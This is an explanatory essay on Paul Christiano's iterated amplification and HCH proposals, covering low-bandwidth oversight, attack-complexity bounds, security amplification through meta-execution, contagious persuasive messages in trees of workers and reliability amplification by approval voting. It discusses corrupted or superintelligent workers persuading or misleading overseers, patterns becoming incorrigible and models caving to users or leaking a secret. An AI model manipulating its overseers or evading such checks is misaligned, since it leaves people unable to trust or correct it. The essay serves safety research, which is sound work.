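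Saunders warned against counting evidence for one design in favour of the other. A sensible person who reads a page, understands what the council wants and notices when something looks odd is a high-bandwidth overseer. Christiano's hopes for security rest mainly on the low-bandwidth design, whose workers may never see enough to notice anything odd. Someone making the local-computation argument can easily assume both the decent, sensible people of the high-bandwidth design and the low-bandwidth design's protection against attacks. The participant who recalled the 2016 exchange wished that Christiano had published a warning in big letters telling readers to throw out their old intuitions.

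### A hundred million possible inputs

Christiano wrote that he felt "pretty safe" relying on there being no attack among 10⁸ questions, and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰. He didn't know where between them attacks would begin to appear. He had in mind a worker who was a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher and whom colleagues had briefed on every problem they could think of, so the guess may not hold for an ordinary recruit.

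Picking one item out of 10⁸ takes about 27 bits of information, since 2²⁷ is roughly 134 million. Picking one out of 10³⁰ takes about 100 bits. Saunders worked out roughly what each number would let a worker see:

| What the worker sees | 10⁸ inputs (27 bits) | 10³⁰ inputs (100 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
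| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

The same number of bits allows more words of typical English than of random text, because English is predictable and many ten-word strings would never occur. Saunders's figure for typical English still looks generous. It implies about 2.6 bits a word, whereas a common estimate is about one bit per letter, or roughly 5 bits a word. On that estimate the limits would be nearer 5 words and 20. The question "Should the city sign the contract?" has six words, which is close to the stricter limit. A persuasive note from the filter supplier wouldn't fit within either limit, although its opening sentence might fit within the looser one.

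The limit also has to cover everything that a worker sees during a turn. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages, so if a worker could read any number of ten-word messages, an attack could be spread across them. Suppose the worker asks sixteen sub-questions and has 27 bits for the whole turn. Even if the original question used none of them, each answer could carry less than two bits, barely enough to distinguish "yes", "no" and "unclear". With 100 bits, each answer could be one of about 64 possibilities. The worker would therefore have to do most of the work using pointers that it never opens.

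### Measuring how complex a question is

Christiano didn't want to measure a question by its length. He imagined somebody asking him to pick a question at random. He might type random characters, ask about something in his own life, or divide all possible questions into groups and toss a coin to choose among them. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he ends up with question Q. The complexity of Q is then

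k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, the complexity is in bits. A question he would pick once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one he would pick once in 10⁸ tries has about 27. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of at least one in 10⁸. Limiting complexity to 27 bits therefore leaves at most about 10⁸ inputs, which connects this measure to Saunders's finite set.

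Christiano allowed only ways of picking questions that were "not-actively-evil". If he had included "write the most manipulative message you can", some attacks would have counted as simple. His measure therefore describes how likely someone is to hit on an attack without trying, not how hard a hostile person would find it to write one. A hostile person can deliberately send the rarest question in the permitted set, so the set must contain no attacks at all, even rare ones.

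Christiano hoped that the simplest attack would be more complex than the simplest questions the tree has to ask. Even if it is, this protects the workers only if splitting a question makes it simpler.

### When a sub-question is simpler than its parent

Some sub-questions come up in many tasks. Christiano's example is "When did [a] happen?", which a worker might ask to find out whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. A question with many possible parents is more likely to come up at random, so it has lower complexity.

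To turn this into a bound, he supposed that half the time he would pick a question in a particular way, by first drawing a parent question at random and then choosing one of the sub-questions that arise in answering it. Suppose that each parent has N sub-questions. The chance of drawing a given parent Qᵢ is µ(Qᵢ), and the chance of then choosing the sub-question Q′ is 1/N. Because he uses this method only half the time, that parent contributes µ(Qᵢ)/2N to the probability of Q′. Adding up the contributions of all its possible parents gives

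µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The sub-question Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The bound guarantees this when Q has less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all possible parents. That means somebody who saw only Q′ would have little chance of guessing which parent it came from.

Take N = 16, so that the threshold is 1/32, and suppose that every possible parent has a complexity of 40 bits.

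- With 64 equally likely parents, each holds 1/64 of the total. The probability of the sub-question is at least 64 × 2⁻⁴⁰ / 32, or 2⁻³⁹, so its complexity is at most 39 bits and the split has made the question simpler.
- With 32 parents, the bound is 40 bits, the same as for the parent.
- With 16 parents, the bound is 41 bits, which guarantees no reduction. The sub-question may still be simpler than its parent, but this calculation can't show it.

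If each level removed only one bit, the tree would need 14 levels to get from 40 bits to below 27. With sixteen sub-questions at every step, the bottom level alone would have about 70 million billion workers. If each sub-question had 1,024 equally likely parents, every step would remove at least 5 bits, and three levels and about 4,000 workers would be enough. The scheme therefore works best with sub-questions that could belong to almost any task.

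A sub-question like "Should the city sign the contract if the company removes clause 14?" is bad by this standard, because hardly anybody would ask it except while deciding whether to sign. One parent has nearly all the probability, and the bound allows the sub-question to be up to 5 bits more complex than that parent. Still, a competent adviser might well ask this question. Adding context to a sub-question helps the next worker answer it well but also weakens the guarantee.

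Christiano thought his bound was pessimistic for two reasons. Real questions come from a varied stream, which in effect gives each sub-question more possible parents. Some sub-questions are also clearly simpler than their parents, so he would be likely to hit on them without going through a parent. The first reason helps little against an attacker, who can choose one particular question. The second matters more for the water contract. Its 300 pages might hold 750,000 bits, and nobody could reduce that to 27 by removing one or even five bits at a time. But if workers keep halving the text, and its complexity falls roughly in proportion, they need only about fifteen cuts.

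"There's no way that this is the right definition to use", he wrote, and he expected that researchers could find a better one. He suspected that a good way of splitting questions would need a property called small-set expansion, which here would mean roughly that any small collection of sub-questions could have come from a much larger collection of parents. That would exclude cases like the one with sixteen parents. He invited others to continue the analysis, as the calculation so far only outlines how a proof might go.

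### Looking for attacks by hand

Christiano proposed searching for simple attacks. A person who comes up with a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year. Ten people would produce about 2 million a year and take about 50 years to get through 10⁸ questions.

He nevertheless called the test easy, because he didn't expect people to think up and try every question separately. Somebody can, for example, produce thousands of questions by filling one template with different names, and the team then needs to try only those that look like possible attacks. He also suspected that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people picking questions at random. A tenfold gain would cut the 50 years to five, and a thousandfold gain would cut them to less than three weeks. At 10³⁰, even a thousandfold gain would leave the team with 500 billion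 billion years of work.

These gains depend on knowing roughly what an attack looks like. A team that expects threats and clever arguments will skip a harmless-looking phrase that happens to affect people strangely. A random search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the set contains no attacks. Suppose the set contains a single attack, and each random draw has a one in 10⁸ chance of selecting it. A hundred million draws would miss it 37 per cent of the time, and reducing that to 1 per cent would take about 460 million draws.

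Christiano would have been surprised if the search had found an attack on a careful worker, and he thought he could probably strengthen the worker against any it did find. Somebody would then have to repeat at least part of the search, because the earlier results would apply to the worker before the change. He suggested that teams could mix the search with collecting training data. None of his numbers came from an actual search.

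Researchers have since looked for better ways to estimate the chance of very rare failures in trained models. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares methods for estimating how often a model's output has some property when this happens too rarely for ordinary sampling to detect. One method is importance sampling, which deliberately draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the failure and then corrects the estimate for this. Christiano's search team would do something similar, without the correction.

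ARC also hopes to infer the frequency of rare, unacceptable behaviour from the learned algorithm, without running it on sample inputs. That could help to check a model that has replaced a human worker, but nobody can infer a person's behaviour this way. A low estimated frequency isn't enough when an attacker chooses the input, because someone who knows which question triggers a failure can cause it every time, even if it would occur only once in a billion ordinary questions.

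### The worker as a lookup table

If a human worker can receive only a finite number of inputs, a researcher could in principle give the worker every input, record the responses in a lookup table and use the table in the worker's place. If the worker's answers vary, the researcher could try each input many times and record how often each response comes up. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

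With 10⁸ inputs and 100 characters for each response, the table would take up about 10 gigabytes and fit on a phone. A table with 10³⁰ entries wouldn't fit on all the world's computers combined.

The people who prepare the responses can take as long as they like, as Alice's team could when writing its table. Saunders suggested asking whether a community of AI researchers with plenty of time could train somebody to spot an ambiguity, rather than whether somebody with fifteen minutes would spot it.

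Wei Dai wondered what the human workers still contributed. If they can't use their natural understanding of other people, he argued, they become "human transistors" who carry out a mechanical procedure, and the researchers might as well program a computer to do it. Christiano gave two reasons for keeping the scheme. First, the researchers might find a procedure that works but is too slow to use, and iterated amplification could train a model to approximate it quickly. Second, even a person restricted to small inputs can respond in far more ways than a hand-written program. He thought the first reason mattered more, but Wei Dai pointed out that it doesn't require a human worker.

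Christiano's examples support the second reason. A human worker might be asked to list some facts that relate humans, age and the ocean, and might reply that young humans don't know how to swim in the ocean. The question is short enough to be fairly safe, and the worker answers it from a lifetime of common knowledge that would be tedious to program. But the worker can supply that knowledge only in small pieces, without seeing why the question was asked, and so can't add, for example, that the beach in question has a lifeguard.

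### Whether such workers can build up to any task

Christiano accepted that his proposal would leave an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion or so most common questions. He called such a worker universal if enough copies of it, suitably organized, could reach any level of intelligence. Otherwise, groups of them would get stuck at some level however many copies were added. He didn't require a group to know everything a person knows. It might never be able to translate French unaided, for example, but it could learn to consult a dictionary or translator.

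Computer scientists have designed Turing machines with fewer than thirty rules that can run any program, so a very small table could in principle carry out any computation if somebody supplied the right program. A tree of workers has the harder task of finding the right computation for itself while staying honest and correctable.

Christiano hoped to find a small "core" of questions and responses that would become more competent as the tree grew, without introducing harmful optimization. If people are universal at all, some core must exist, because it could include every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. But a core that large offers no protection against attacks, and he thought that finding a small one would require a better understanding of intelligence. Assuming that amplification works well, he gave about a 50 per cent chance that it would use an explicit core that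 people understand, and 50 per cent that it would use a messy one learned from humans.

Christiano's evidence that tiny inputs can add up to something useful included a game he had played three times. Two players argue about what a picture shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then defend the claim about the ears by saying that two lines meet at an angle of 60 degrees. The players keep making simpler claims until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily, and that a tree of workers could follow the same chain of claims in reverse to recognize the cat. But three games are very few, and both players could see the whole picture when they decided what to claim, which no worker in a low-bandwidth tree can do.

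Even a universal core might not be good enough in practice. A commenter on Wei Dai's post gave the example of predicting a property of a molecule. A trained model might learn to do this directly from measurements, but a tree that divided the task into steps might have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, which could be much harder for a model to learn. Christiano replied that the trained model only needs to find whatever pattern a conventional model would have used. He conceded that the pattern might sometimes be an opaque rule that happens to work, which would need a separate safety argument.

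Saunders thought that workers with more information could be competent but might end up pursuing bad outcomes, while workers with very little might avoid this but be too incompetent to keep the user in control. He was unsure whether any limit in between would make workers both safe and competent enough. Christiano regarded this as one of the ways his whole approach might fail. In March 2018 he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems* (2018), listed as one possible obstacle that some important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to divide safely. Half the prize went to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces.

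Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that small inputs might not protect the tree even if they protected every worker. He reasoned that a tree useful for general questions can probably run any program, so an attacker could send it a program disguised as a question. The workers would carry out the program step by step, each sincerely answering a small, harmless question, and the tree would return whatever the attacker wanted. Langlois pointed out that many computer systems can run arbitrary programs although nobody designed them to, and that attackers already exploit this by rearranging pieces of a program's own code. He credited Saunders with the further point that if the designers tolerate such inputs because they are hard to find, limiting what each worker sees may make it harder for the tree to recognize one.

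## Harmful messages that pass from worker to worker

Some worker in the tree has to deal with the filter supplier's note about its failures, even if reading the note could turn a worker against the council. In October 2016, Christiano proposed a way for a group of workers to use such a document without any one worker reading all of it.

Christiano called the problem security amplification. Given a worker, A, who takes a second to answer, the task is to organize many copies of A into a group, A⁺, that may take a day to answer but is much harder to attack. He measured security by how hard it is to find an input that makes a worker fail to do even roughly what people want. He thought this more meaningful than the share of inputs that are bad, because a bad input does little harm if nobody can find it.

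He wanted each round to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack. If an attack takes a day to find at first, ten rounds that each double the time raise it to 1,024 days, while ten rounds that each add a day raise it to 11.

A model that imitates a person well also copies the person's weaknesses, so a threat that works on the person will probably work on the model. Christiano therefore wanted to alternate security amplification with distillation, so that each round would remove some of the human weaknesses, though not weaknesses that the training had introduced. The method also needs a starting worker who is already fairly hard to attack, and he thought people were.

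A secure group would also be a better judge for a large search, because the search can find an answer that exploits a flaw in a less secure judge.

### How a group reads a sentence

Christiano's proposed method was meta-execution. Every message consists of some text and pointers to other messages or to workers. A worker can open a pointer, start a new worker, send a message or reply. Suppose the supplier's note contains the sentence "Reporting failures causes panic." A group might handle it like this:

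1. A worker receives the question "What does [a] claim?", where [a] points to the sentence. The worker leaves [a] closed and asks others to divide it into words.
2. Some workers look at one character each and answer whether it is a space.
3. Four workers open one word each. The one who sees "panic" doesn't know what is supposed to cause it, but can answer questions about the word, such as whether it names something harmful.
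4. Another worker sees only that the sentence has the form "[b] causes [c]".
5. The worker who has to find out whether the supplier has a record of failures sees "The supplier claims that [b] causes [c]". This worker can ask whether the claim has any bearing on the record, and drop it if it doesn't.

No worker has read the sentence. The group can produce its final answer the same way, by asking for the first character, then the first character of what remains, and so on. Workers can even produce a single character by answering a series of yes-or-no questions about its code number.

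Each worker is also a saved copy. When somebody asks the "panic" worker a question, the system creates a new copy that remembers the exchange and leaves the original unchanged. A corrupted worker can therefore affect others only through its replies, or if somebody keeps consulting the corrupted copy. If workers also have budgets, a corrupted worker can use up only its own.

Only a few workers look directly at pieces of the note. The rest see what other workers have written. Christiano wanted workers to avoid writing anything they couldn't safely read themselves, and he hoped a hostile author would have to do extra work to overcome this caution. He tried the idea on three imagined weaknesses, but warned that his discussion was informal.

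### A phrase that makes a worker fail

In the simplest case, a worker fails badly when it sees a particular phrase. Christiano's example was "not playing solitaire". He also considered a worse version, in which the worker fails if it even thinks of the phrase. Such a worker might read the letters one at a time, get as far as "not playing so", guess how the phrase could end, and fail.

Under meta-execution, no worker needs to see the phrase in the document. One worker sees that [x] doesn't have the property [z], and another sees that [z] means performing some action [w]. The attacker has to create a situation in which a worker writes or thinks of the phrase unprompted. Workers can make this harder by choosing their words partly at random. If a phrase has three places where a worker picks among ten equally good wordings, the attacker gets the exact phrase on average once in a thousand attempts.

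The group could instead try to find the phrase and avoid it. Christiano didn't count this as a solution, because he wanted to protect workers from attackers cleverer than they are, who could find phrases the workers would miss.

Random wording doesn't help if the dangerous phrase is common, such as "one more". Christiano thought it fair to say that a worker vulnerable to such a phrase was too insecure to start with. Even a rare phrase will turn up by accident somewhere in a large enough tree, and he left those accidents to methods for handling chance failures.

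Reading a thousand-word message one character at a time would be extremely slow. Christiano proposed spreading the work over several rounds. One round could split sentences into words and train a model that handles whole sentences safely. The next could split long messages into sentences and give them to that model.

### An argument that convinces when it shouldn't

Handling words carefully does not protect against a bad argument that people find compelling, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano expected a good worker to cope with arguments from other people, but he worried about arguments from more intelligent systems, which might be able to persuade a worker of almost anything.

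Christiano proposed dividing up the judging as well. A worker would receive a question such as "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and would need a way to answer it other than opening all three and judging by intuition. The worker might ask whether anybody has independent evidence for [a], or whether arguments of this form have misled people before. Christiano believed that people could find procedures that were at least slightly more abstract than a direct appeal to intuition, and more accurate. He considered this largely an empirical question.

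Christiano also suggested a way to recognize an unreasonably convincing argument. Suppose somebody tells the worker on question 9 in advance, "The supplier will give you an argument, and afterwards you will leave its failures out of your report." If the worker trusted her own judgement of such arguments, she could leave the failures out without hearing the argument. Most people would instead suspect that the supplier was about to fool them. In his view, a person has misjudged an argument if, once they fully understood how it persuaded them, they wouldn't think it should have persuaded them.

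Dividing the judging among workers gives them a record to inspect. They can see that somebody concluded [x] from [a] and [b], and consider whether that was right. If a single step contained a trick, another round can split that step into smaller ones. But the workers may misjudge the record, and those who check their judgement may make mistakes too. An attacker might construct an argument that convinces the workers at every level.

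Christiano described this as a kind of fixed point, a term that mathematicians use for a value that a calculation returns unchanged. It would put a ceiling on what security amplification can achieve. Let F be the difficulty of finding such an argument, and let Dₙ be the difficulty of finding the easiest attack after n rounds. Then

Dₙ ≤ F for every n,

because the argument still works as an attack after every round. Suppose F is 100 days in the earlier example, where the difficulty doubles each time. The seventh round should raise the difficulty to 128 days but gets it only to 100, and all later rounds achieve nothing.

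Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He wasn't even sure that such an argument would count as an attack, since an argument that survives so much scrutiny may be convincing for reasons the person endorses. But people can endorse bad reasons. Suppose the worker on question 9 believes that experienced operators understand their equipment better than inspectors do, so she accepts the supplier's word over the register of incidents. A copy of her who reviews the decision applies the same rule and approves it, as does the copy who reviews the review. The council then gets a false report on the filters, whether this is a successful attack or just a mistaken belief.

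### An intuition that nobody can take apart

Some judgements have no steps to inspect. A person may answer a question in twenty seconds without knowing how they did it. Christiano thought most of these intuitions might be sound and a few extremely unreliable. His example was somebody who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could make the whole decision depend on one of the unreliable intuitions.

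The group can test an intuition even though it can't inspect how the intuition arises. Suppose the supplier's case depends on the intuition that preventing a panic justifies keeping quiet about a fault. Workers could ask the same question about an airline, a hospital or a bridge, and vary the number of people at risk. Other workers could look for reasons to distrust people's intuitions about panics. The worker at the top could then treat the original intuition as one piece of evidence among several.

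This makes the attacker's job harder, because the attacker now needs an intuition that misleads people in nearly every version of the question, not just a cleverly worded scenario. If such an intuition exists, asking again will produce the same wrong answer and more confidence in it. The precautions also turn one twenty-second judgement into dozens of questions for every intuition on which an important decision depends.

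### What happened to meta-execution

Christiano thought that people could test much of this with few resources by playing the workers themselves. They could compare decisions made through meta-execution with decisions made directly. They could also pick a simple idea and check whether a group could make decisions without anyone encountering it, even when the inputs were designed to bring it up. Christiano had spent part of the previous summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project, which made him significantly more optimistic about these claims, but he gave no measurements.

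AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learns from a fixed calculation of who has won, which nothing on the board can corrupt. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* suggested changing this set-up so that the program could influence its judge, then checking whether training became unstable.

Even in 2016, Christiano was most uncertain about whether meta-execution could work at all while keeping the workers aligned. He later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was now clear to him that meta-execution "on its own can't work". He didn't explain why in the note. In the discussion of his prize, he said that a reader's comment had ruled out some of his arguments for security amplification and forced him to lower his goals, although he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

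One likely obstacle is that people have abilities they can't divide up, such as translating French, the example in *Universality and Security Amplification*. A worker who sees the whole French sentence is exposed to whatever it contains, but the translation gets worse if no worker sees the whole sentence.

Some of the lost abilities may be useful for security. A person checking translation software can look at a finished sentence, notice that it is nonsense, and trace the fault back through the program. A participant in a later discussion pointed out that a group using meta-execution doesn't seem able to check itself this way, because nobody sees the finished sentence. Another critic compared meta-execution to programming. Whoever divides up the task can make a mistake that creates a weakness the original worker never had.

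### Messages that are good at being passed on

In the three test cases, the danger comes from outside the tree. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that HCH could also produce harmful messages by itself. He imagined a worker far down the tree who ignores the assigned question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and then gives an argument. If the worker above finds this persuasive, they pass it up to the next worker, who has to make the same decision.

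Suppose each worker asks ten sub-questions and the tree has six levels below the top, so there are a million workers at the bottom. If one in 10,000 of them sends an urgent message instead of an answer, 100 such messages start up the tree. Six readers must pass a message on for it to reach the final answer. If each reader has a 50 per cent chance of doing so, the message gets through about 1.6 per cent of the time. If the chance is 90 per cent, it gets through 53 per cent of the time. A moderately higher chance at each step therefore makes the message about 34 times as likely to reach the final answer.

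A message may be persuasive partly because it is true, but also because it is urgent, flattering or frightening. Workers at each level select which messages to pass on, so the council could end up reading the one that spreads best out of a very large number. This could happen even if every worker was trying to help and none spent fifteen minutes planning a manipulation.

The numbers here are invented, and the calculation assumes that readers decide independently. If all the workers are copies of one person, a message that fools the first reader may well fool the other five, so it will get through more often than calculated. But workers who only answer the question they are given would discard nearly all urgent messages at the first step. A worker who asked what clause 14 means has little reason to pass on a warning about something else. Wentworth's argument is therefore stronger for messages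 that look like proper answers but happen to be slanted.

Small inputs would keep any one worker from reading a long appeal, but they wouldn't end the selection among messages. Workers could still pass a pointer to a long message up the tree. Some worker would eventually have to use that message, and the tree's safety would then depend on how carefully the group broke it into parts.

Christiano had a similar worry about groups in general. He wrote in *Universality and Security Amplification* that a group selects among the patterns and behaviours that spread through it, and that some of these might become "powerful incorrigible consequentialists". A consequentialist here is anything that chooses actions by the results it expects. For instance, a habit of splitting questions in a certain way might spread because it produces answers that other workers like to reuse. Christiano feared that such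 a pattern could eventually steer the group towards its own ends.

He thought this was probably solvable by applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups of workers as well as to individual workers. But he found the problem complicated and confusing, and said that researchers mainly lacked tools for analysing it. His solution requires a working method of security amplification, and he later said that meta-execution alone isn't one.

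### Careful workers and what they cost

Wei Dai doubted that Wentworth could draw conclusions about HCH from human organizations, because people in a company want different things and the company has to economize on staff, while the idealized tree has as many copies of one person as it needs, all with the same values. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people where everybody seemed to want the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that even well-meaning people tend, by reflex, to hide evidence against their own answers. Claims are more convincing without the counter-evidence, so they should travel further up the tree. Wentworth's start-up experience supports the point about coordination better than the point about contagious messages, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

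Another participant thought a cautious person could organize HCH to resist all this. The worker at the top could pass the council's question unchanged to many teams that try different approaches, while other teams criticize their work. Workers could ask about anything ambiguous and follow pointers back to the original question for context. More than 99 per cent of the tree's work could go into such checks.

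At that rate, the tree does more than 100 hours of work for every hour spent on the question itself. The extra work doesn't matter in an idealized tree, but the participant conceded that such elaborate structures would be impractical for iterated amplification, and found iterated amplification harder to argue for. Pointers back to the original question also weaken the protection from small inputs, because a worker who follows them learns more about the task and may open something harmful.

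Wentworth raised a further problem that extra labour doesn't solve. Someone who can't tell real expertise from a convincing imitation probably can't judge which critics can, either. If the person at the top doesn't know what the checkers should look for, watching them work won't reveal what they have missed. The other participant was fairly confident that a carefully chosen team would work out the necessary precautions once it had access to HCH. Wentworth answered that a team that couldn't list the precautions beforehand had no reason to expect that it would work them out later.

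Experiments could help in some cases where the critics can't. A participant suggested that HCH is especially vulnerable to contagious messages because it rarely tests its answers against the world, and asked whether a tree of people working in a laboratory would do better. For question 10, the city could build a small trial plant and measure the lead in the treated water, and a persuasive message wouldn't change the reading. No similar test can show whether the company will keep its promises for twenty years. Wentworth also expected people to reflexively avoid tests that they thought would prove them wrong.

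Random wording makes it harder to force a particular phrase on a worker, but it may do little against selection. It gives workers more versions of each message to choose from, and they may pass on the most persuasive one.

Red teams, whose job is to look for attacks, would have to test whole trees as well as individual workers. A slanted summary of the supplier's record might not visibly harm anyone who reads it but still displace better answers at each level of the tree. To detect this, a team could plant harmless false claims at the bottom of a tree and compare how many reach the top with how many dull but true claims do. Developers now run systems in which many language models exchange messages, so the team could run this test without a million people. But each trial would require running a whole tree, whereas testing one worker takes a single question.

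Wei Dai later asked why people had almost stopped discussing security amplification and meta-execution. He had searched the forum LessWrong and found one passing mention of either term in three years. He wondered whether researchers no longer considered the problem important, had run out of ideas, or were too few to work on everything. One reader replied that both proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

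## Random failures and the use of redundant workers

A worker can also go wrong without being attacked. For example, a copy of Christiano might feel an urge to cause mass destruction after reading only ordinary input. If each worker independently has a one-in-a-million chance of feeling this urge, a tree of a million workers has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one who does.

Suppose each worker fails with probability ε, independently of the others, and a single failure is enough to spoil the council's answer. A tree of N workers then gives a good answer only if all N of them work properly, so the risk for the whole tree is

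1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

If ten workers each fail 1 per cent of the time, the risk that at least one fails is about 10 per cent. If a thousand workers each fail 0.1 per cent of the time, the risk is about 63 per cent, although each worker is ten times as reliable. Keeping the risk below 1 per cent in a tree of a million workers would require each worker to fail no more than about once in 100 million turns.

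Training can make this worse. If a model learns to imitate the ten-worker tree exactly, failures included, it will fail about 10 per cent of the time. A tree of ten copies of that model will fail 63 per cent of the time, and after another round, failure is almost certain.

The formula overstates the harm done by honest mistakes. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), which models how AI agents pass information to one another, uses the same kind of formula and says it is too harsh for a long text in which one wrong fact usually does little damage. Agents also repair some of their errors. For *MASIF* (2026), annotators traced local errors when several language-model agents worked together. In 20.3 per cent of cases an agent corrected itself, and in 14.3 per cent it found a way around the problem. A worker with one short turn has less chance to do either, but the council could still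 make a sound decision if a worker added up the yearly fees slightly wrong. A corrupted worker is more dangerous because it can choose the error that does the most damage.

### Three workers and a vote

Engineers who need a reliable result from unreliable computers often run the calculation three times and take the majority answer. In October 2016, Christiano proposed a similar method for workers, called reliability amplification. Three workers receive the same question, talk for a while, and each propose an answer. They then hold an approval vote, in which each worker may approve any number of the proposals. The group returns the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

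Christiano assumed the worst about failures. With probability ε a worker is actively hostile, and otherwise it means well. The chance that exactly two of the three are bad is 3ε²(1 − ε), and the chance that all three are bad is ε³. Together these come to

3ε² − 2ε³.

If ε is 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent. Christiano gave up on these cases because the bad workers can outvote the good one.

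The chance that exactly one worker is bad is 3ε(1 − ε)², or 2.9 per cent, which is about a hundred times as high. If the group picked a proposal at random in that case, the bad one would win a third of the time. The total risk would still be about 1 per cent, and the group would have used three workers to do no better than one. Let q be the chance that a lone bad worker's proposal wins. The total risk is then

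3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³.

| Chance that a lone bad worker wins (q) | Risk for the group, if ε is 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.32% |
| 20% | 0.62% |
| 33% (random pick) | 1.01% |
| 50% | 1.50% |

The gain from redundancy depends on whether good workers can recognize each other, or at least good proposals. A bad worker who argues unusually well could make the group less safe than a single worker.

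Christiano hoped that good workers would do at least somewhat better than chance, because the procedure can be repeated with groups in place of single workers. If good workers always recognize each other, a second round uses nine workers and reduces the risk to less than one in three million. But if a lone bad worker wins 20 per cent of the time, each round removes only about 40 per cent of the risk. A hundredfold reduction would take about nine rounds and nearly 20,000 workers for each question.

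Where the votes take place also matters. Suppose good workers always recognize each other. If three workers vote on every question in the ten-worker tree, the risk falls from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent. If the designers instead run the whole tree three times and vote only on the final answer, the risk falls to 2.6 per cent for the same number of workers. In the thousand-worker tree, voting on every question reduces the risk from 63 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but voting only at the end raises it to 69 per cent, because most of the trees have already failed before the vote.

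### What the good workers need

Computers that add up the same numbers correctly will get the same total, but three good workers who advise the council may give three different sensible answers. Christiano imagined a worker who picks at random among 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. If workers with different good answers can't agree on one, the bad answer looks like any other minority opinion, and voting can't bring the risk of a bad answer below 1 per cent.

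Approval voting helps here because a worker can approve a good answer that it wouldn't have given itself. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) tested a related method, in which one language model produces an answer, several others vote on whether it is acceptable, and the first model tries again if too few approve. In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and then gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials when a user insisted on one. With six voters, 15.6 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong, at about 6.6 times the cost. In another test, a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret, and the failure rate fell from 22 to 3.2 per cent.

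In the maths test, the checkers approved good answers 73 per cent of the time and bad ones 21 per cent. The method can work with thousands of different good answers, as long as at least one of them gets more approval than any bad answer. Watts and Sokol admit that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible answers is enormous. Their tests show that models can sometimes recognize a good answer, but they included no hostile checkers, so they don't show whether models could do so while one argued against them.

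A worker's turn usually involves several decisions, which makes agreement harder. Suppose three workers must find out what a contract would cost over twenty years. One plans to work year by year, another to price each service separately, and the third to start from the company's accounts. If they vote for the year-by-year worker's first sub-question, only that worker knows what to ask next, so the other two can't take over if it fails. Christiano therefore wanted the workers to agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue.

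He also assumed that the workers would have roughly equal abilities. If the bad worker is a superintelligence and the good ones are ordinary people, it will probably dominate the discussion. Even if it can't get its own proposal accepted, it may tip the vote towards an honest proposal that contains a mistake the others are unlikely to notice. The limits on time and input in the local-computation argument help somewhat, because they apply to corrupted workers too. They help less if the corrupted worker is a trained model that can do much more than its colleagues in the same time.

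Finally, the discussion uses up thinking time. If three workers have fifteen minutes each and spend six minutes comparing proposals, each has nine minutes left for the question. Christiano didn't know whether anything could make up for this loss.

### What each round gains and loses

Iterated amplification would have to combine two procedures. Capability amplification, the ordinary amplification step, makes the system more capable but less reliable, and reliability amplification does the opposite.

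Suppose a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the system's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′. A round of reliability amplification subtracts Δ from its capability and divides its failure rate by R. Christiano's condition for making progress on both is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The logarithms appear because changes in the failure rate multiply from round to round, while changes in capability add. After one capability round, it takes log R′ / log R reliability rounds to bring the failure rate back to where it was. Those rounds reduce capability by Δ × log R′ / log R, and the system makes progress only if this reduction is less than Δ′.

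For example, suppose a capability round adds 3 units and makes failures ten times as common, while a reliability round subtracts 1 unit. If good workers always recognize each other, a reliability round can reduce a 1 per cent failure rate about 33-fold. The left side of the condition is then 3 and the right side about 0.7 (using base-10 logarithms), so the system makes progress. But if a lone bad worker wins 20 per cent of the time, R is only about 1.6 and the right side is 4.9. Undoing the damage from one capability round would then take five reliability rounds, which would subtract 5 units after a gain of only 3.

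A smaller initial failure rate ε also makes R larger. When good workers always recognize each other, the new failure rate is roughly 3ε², so R is about 1/(3ε). With a small enough ε, the condition is almost certain to hold, but Christiano noted that the reliability of the human and the training method limits how small ε can be. He called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing" and thought cascading failures could be fatal to the approach if reliability amplification didn't work well.

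### Where a random failure would come from

A reader of Christiano's proposal was puzzled about what these failures were. If a worker nearly always fails on a certain question, asking three workers makes matters worse. Even with a failure rate of 60 per cent, at least two of the three will fail 65 per cent of the time. The reader realized that security amplification deals with such questions, and that reliability amplification must deal with a worker who becomes incorrigible by chance, whatever the question.

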